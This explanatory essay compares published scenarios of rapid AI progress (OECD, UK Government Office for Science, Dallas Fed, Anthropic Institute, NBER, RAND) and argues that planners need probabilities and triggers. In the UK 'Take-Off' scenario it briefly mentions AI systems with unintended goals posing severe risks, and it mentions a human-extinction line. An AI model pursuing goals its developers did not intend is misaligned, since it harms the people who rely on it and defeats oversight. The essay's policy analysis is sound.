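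The respondents may also have relied too heavily on past trends. The survey showed historical data prominently beside each question, and Karger and colleagues accept that this could have kept the forecasts close to those trends.

When the researchers averaged the curves, they capped growth at 10% a year so that a few extreme forecasts wouldn't dominate the variance. The cap has little effect on the economists' results, since even under rapid progress their averaged curve has less than a tenth of its probability above 10%. It also leaves the headline medians unchanged. But it can make the scenario seem much less important in the forecasts of anyone who expects explosive growth. For example, if a forecaster gives a 14% chance of 30% growth and expects 2.4% otherwise, the difference between scenarios contributes about 92 to the variance without the cap and about 7 with it.

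Raising the cap wouldn't be enough to capture such beliefs, because the researchers asked for only three percentiles. Adding a 5% chance of 30% growth to a forecast of around 2.5% would hardly move those percentiles, although it would raise the mean by more than a percentage point. To detect such views, the researchers would have had to ask respondents for their means or for the probability of growth above some high level, such as 10% or 20%.

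The omission matters most for the AI experts. A quarter of them gave a median growth forecast of 10% or more for 2045–2049 under rapid progress, which means that each expert in that quarter saw at least a 50% chance of growth at or above the cap.

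## Official AI scenarios published without probabilities

The economists had to put a probability on each of their three scenarios. Governments and research institutes have also published scenarios of rapid AI progress, but usually without probabilities. Many readers of these scenarios are officials who have to decide how much to spend preparing for such a future.

### The OECD's four trajectories

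In February 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a working paper on what the best AI systems might be able to do by 2030. The paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), draws on published research, interviews with nine experts and extrapolations of past trends.

In "Progress Stalls", AI stays roughly where it was in 2025. In "Progress Slows", it can handle well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days. In "Progress Continues", it can handle many professional computer tasks that take a person a month. In "Progress Accelerates", AI matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive abilities, learns on the job, and works towards broad goals that it can revise if circumstances change. Robots mostly still lag behind people. Hobbs and colleagues include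 far superhuman AI only in a variant of this scenario, and they call that variant speculative.

The two faster scenarios differ in how quickly the length of task that AI can complete doubles. "Progress Continues" keeps the doubling time constant, while in "Progress Accelerates" each doubling is 10% faster than the one before. If the first doubling takes seven months, the long-run rate for software tasks, and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, "Progress Accelerates" would have about 16 doublings between October 2025 and mid-2030, compared with 8 in "Progress Continues". Tasks would become about 65,000 times as long, compared with about 280 times. The accelerating curve would reach infinity in August 2031, so it can't extend far past 2030.

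Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities, because they think the uncertainty is too great. They also say the four scenarios don't cover every possibility. They advise governments to consider the whole range when making policy.

The OECD says the paper contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of AI's risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Hobbs and colleagues, in turn, interviewed Bengio and thank the Safety Report's writing team for their input, so similar views in the two documents shouldn't be counted as independent judgements.

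### Britain's five scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, developed a set of AI scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It chose five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate, and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative, not the five they thought most likely. The June 2026 update, *AI Scenarios 2030*, keeps the general method and adds job losses as a sixth uncertainty.

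AI progress slows in two of the new scenarios, continues in two and accelerates sharply in one, "Take-Off". In that scenario, AI outperforms human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. The economy grows substantially, but many people lose their jobs. Developers neglect safety as they race one another, and AI systems with unintended goals pose severe risks.

The Office wants departments to use the scenarios as a common starting point for testing policies and making contingency plans. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that departments can add their own policies and compare the results. This approach suits readers who will choose the policy, for the same reason that climate negotiators need separate figures for each policy.

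However, there is only one version of Take-Off, which combines very fast progress with weak cooperation and poor security. The two scenarios in which progress continues differ in how well countries cooperate, so a department can compare how a policy performs in each. If a policy fails in Take-Off, the department won't know whether the speed or the weak cooperation caused the failure. A second version with strong cooperation would help to separate the two.

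The Office placed estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its report. The five scenarios also can't have probabilities that add up to 100%, because the Office expects the real future to combine elements of several. But by 2030 progress will have slowed, continued or accelerated, and the Office could have given each outcome a probability without claiming that any one scenario would come true.

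### The Dallas Fed's drawn lines

Economic scenarios usually show rapid progress as a line on a chart, and readers can't always tell whether anyone calculated that line. A well-known example is *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, published in June 2025 by Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. It plots U.S. economic output per person since 1870 and extends it to 2050 along four paths.

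In one scenario, output per person keeps growing at its historical rate of about 1.9% a year. In the main AI scenario, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to productivity growth for ten years. The journalist John Thornhill, in *Who's right about AI*, gives the resulting growth rate as 2.1%, though adding 0.3 to 1.9 gives 2.2%. With either figure, output per person in 2050 would be only 2–3% higher than in the historical scenario.

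The other two lines show a "singularity", in which AI surpasses human intelligence and keeps improving rapidly. On the benign line, output rises steeply because machines can produce everything. On the other, output falls to zero because humanity is extinct.

Richey objects in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* that neither line comes from a model, a regression or even a spreadsheet, though Wynne and Derr do describe both as hypothetical. The extinction line hardly needs a model, since an economy without people produces nothing, but its date is still a guess. The benign line is harder to defend because nothing determines how steep it should be. It also can't sensibly be weighted into a mean, because if output became infinite by 2050, even a one-in-a-million chance of that would make the mean infinite.

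The main AI case has a better basis, but its 0.3 points are also a choice. They are the bottom of a Goldman Sachs range of 0.3 to 3.0, which has a median of 1.5. An extra 1.5 points for ten years would raise output per person in 2050 by about 16%. The chart therefore shows the lowest estimate in its source and the singularity, but none of the estimates in between.

### The Anthropic Institute's modelled lines

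In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published scenarios that do come from a model. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) treat the economy as a collection of tasks that people or machines can perform. They make assumptions about how many tasks AI can affect, how widely people use it and how much it raises productivity, and the model calculates the effects on output, wages and jobs. The first three rows of the table are assumptions for 2030, and the rest are results.

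| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The gain in GDP is about 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, mainly because the three assumptions multiply. With the productivity gain measured in logarithms, as in the model, the assumptions are 2.5, 3 and about 2.7 times as large as in the modest scenario, which together make AI's effect about 20 times as large. A reader who finds each assumption believable might still doubt that all three will hold together.

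The model shows what follows from the assumptions, but doesn't make them any more likely. Unlike with a drawn line, people can test it by changing its assumptions. Korinek and colleagues had no direct measurement of how easily the economy can add machines and computers, so they tried different values in the extreme scenario. The gain in GDP ranged from 21% to 43%, and the average wage ranged from 9% below its level without AI to 30% above it, so even in this scenario it is unclear whether the average worker gains or loses.

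The extreme scenario is also not a fast takeoff. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, and AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. GDP growth reaches 15.4% in the final year because AI takes over a large share of existing office work, but it averages about 10% a year from mid-2026 to the start of 2030.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that none can yet be ruled out. They offer the model as a way to compare people's expectations.

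### Scenarios built on a budget forecast

In the July 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner start from the official 30-year projections of the U.S. Congressional Budget Office (CBO). They describe four scenarios and discuss how the government might respond to each. They decline to give the scenarios probabilities, a task they think would be "exceedingly difficult".

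In the first three scenarios, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth outside farming and government. These scenarios differ in who receives the extra income and how many people lose their jobs. In the fourth, AI adds one percentage point a year, the number of workers falls by 6%, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population.

In this case, an extra percentage point of growth every year would make GDP about 35% larger after 30 years. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario produces almost the same gain by 2030. Somebody who prepared for the first paper's most severe case could therefore be quite unprepared for Anthropic's.

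Dynan and colleagues calculated the budget effects from the CBO's published estimates of how the budget responds to growth. The CBO projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in three decades. In the first scenario, debt would be 39 percentage points lower, at 136%. About 30 of those points depend on the assumption that government spending will grow more slowly than the economy. Dynan and colleagues warn that this saving may be partly illusory, because Congress has usually kept many kinds of spending roughly stable relative to GDP.

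### Planning with triggers

In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use AI forecasts to organise scenarios. They recommend choosing futures that are plausible, would matter a great deal and have not been adequately prepared for.

They also want forecasters to say how the odds would change if the government acted. An official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell whether a new export control or research programme would make it more or less likely.

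Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners decide when to act by agreeing in advance on *triggers for reassessment*, observable events that will make them revisit their assumptions. Two examples are AI completing software projects that take several weeks, without human help, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume advanced AI is a long way off.

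Safety measures should respond to what AI can do, while help for workers can wait for signs of job losses or changes in productivity. Investment in innovation should continue regardless of the forecasts.

Like Tetlock and Scoblic's short-range questions, triggers let people who disagree about probabilities agree in advance on what would count as evidence. But a trigger may not show which scenario is unfolding.

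The first example can be checked against the OECD's assumptions. In February 2026, the best AI systems could complete about half of software tasks that take a person 12 hours, according to METR figures quoted by the Government Office for Science. Suppose the trigger is completing about half of tasks that take 80 hours, or two working weeks, and the next doubling in task length takes seven months. If the doubling time stayed constant, AI would reach the trigger in about September 2027. If each doubling took 90% as long as the last, AI would reach it less than two months earlier. An official who saw AI reach the trigger would have good reason to drop the two slower scenarios, but could hardly tell the two faster ones apart.

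The time left to respond would be very different, though. Going from two-week tasks to year-long tasks, measured in working time, would take another 32 months at the constant rate, but only about 20 if progress accelerated. A ministry that needs two years to pass and implement a law would therefore be late if progress accelerated. To avoid that, it would have to set an earlier trigger or start work before any trigger was reached.

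The trigger also needs an agreed success rate. AI will complete half of all two-week tasks well before it completes nearly all of them, so officials who hadn't set the rate beforehand could disagree about whether the event had happened.

Automation of AI research is closer to the mechanism behind fast takeoff, but companies hold much of the evidence. Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to monitor this automation in a standard way. They recognise that a company may be reluctant to share its figures if competitors don't, or if it fears regulation. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic suggests that outsiders may have trouble checking the figures even when a company cooperates.

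Korinek and colleagues think economic data may show within a year or two which of their scenarios is closest. By their assumptions, people used AI for about 1.4% of the economy's tasks in mid-2026. Their scenarios imply that this share will reach about 1.9% by mid-2027 in the modest scenario, 2.8% in the substantial one and 4.5% in the extreme one. Nobody can measure the share precisely enough to rely on these gaps. The starting figure assumes that people used AI for 10% of the work it could affect, which was partly a judgement. If the true figure was 15%, the share was already 2.1%, higher than the modest scenario's level a year later. Planners would do better to measure the share the same way each year and watch how fast it grows.

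### What equal billing hides

One objection to publishing scenarios side by side is that the authors often think one is more likely but don't tell readers which.

In the OECD paper, for example, Hobbs and colleagues asked experts what they expected by 2030, and the answers matched the middle scenarios, "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues". The experts considered a wide range of outcomes plausible, which for some included acceleration or superintelligence. The fourth chapter reports all this, but the executive summary leaves out which scenarios the experts expected and mentions only the wide range and their low confidence.

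Those expectations may be out of date, since the analysis used information up to October 2025 and METR reported faster progress at Anthropic a year later. The summary could still have given them, with their date, in one more sentence and without a probability.

Without probabilities, some readers may weight the scenarios equally, as Wigley and Raper did with the SRES set. Equal weighting gives acceleration a 25% chance in the OECD's set and a 20% chance in the British one. Adding a second version of Take-Off to the British set would raise its figure to 33%. The economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, though all three sources define it differently.

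The Office does not rank the British scenarios by likelihood, but it does say that AI will probably operate more autonomously by 2030 and that a few companies will probably still dominate the most advanced systems. A department can plan for both developments without choosing a scenario, but these expectations don't help it decide how seriously to take the Take-Off scenario.

Wynne and Derr ranked their scenarios, writing that there was little evidence for giving either singularity line much weight and calling the small productivity gain "more reasonable". But all the lines appear on one chart. The headline of Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* listed human extinction first, infinite wealth second and Wynne and Derr's main case last. Thornhill's article also opened with extinction. Two articles are weak evidence about readers, but they fit DeAnne Julius's expectation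 that journalists would prefer the more eye-catching scenarios. Wynne and Derr could have made their ranking clearer by putting it in the chart's labels.

When economists publish three scenarios without probabilities, the middle one can look like their forecast. Korinek and colleagues may have strengthened that impression by surveying 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities and use. They ran the model on the answers of the 3,259 respondents who answered every necessary question. The median result was a 2030 GDP 8.6% higher than without AI, very close to the middle, "substantial" scenario. The middle half of the results ran from about 3% to 19%. These figures show what the public's answers imply, and the economists never say they expect the same.

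Sarma and colleagues could reply that planners don't need a ranking to prepare for a serious danger. This is persuasive when preparation takes little effort. A department can rehearse its response to Take-Off in an afternoon whether the chance is 2% or 20%. But to decide whether to retrain a million office workers, it needs to know which figure is closer.

### A budget still needs a number

A budget office can't use four growth rates in one forecast of tax revenue. The CBO's projections assume that AI will add 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the coming decade. Dynan and colleagues could leave out probabilities partly because the CBO had already chosen a number they could build on.

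That number can come from one expected path or from a mixture. Suppose a budget office gives the first of the four scenarios a 20% chance and the CBO's projection an 80% chance. Its mean forecast for debt in three decades is

0.8 × 175% + 0.2 × 136% ≈ 167% of GDP

while its median stays at 175%. The office has to decide which of these to publish, and publishing the scenarios beside it doesn't make that decision unnecessary.

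Dynan and colleagues recommend looking for policies that work reasonably well in all their scenarios, much as in robust decision making. This can make policy less dependent on the forecast. Triggers can also help, by letting a government pass a law now that takes effect only if conditions change. In Korinek and colleagues' model, unemployment among office and professional workers starts at 2.9% and by 2030 reaches 4.5% in the substantial scenario and 17.9% in the extreme one. A law that extended unemployment benefits once the rate passed 8% would provide help in the extreme scenario and cost little in the other two.

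The budget office would still have to estimate the cost of that law. If the extra benefits cost $200 billion a year once triggered, the expected annual cost is $10 billion at a 5% probability and $40 billion at 20%.
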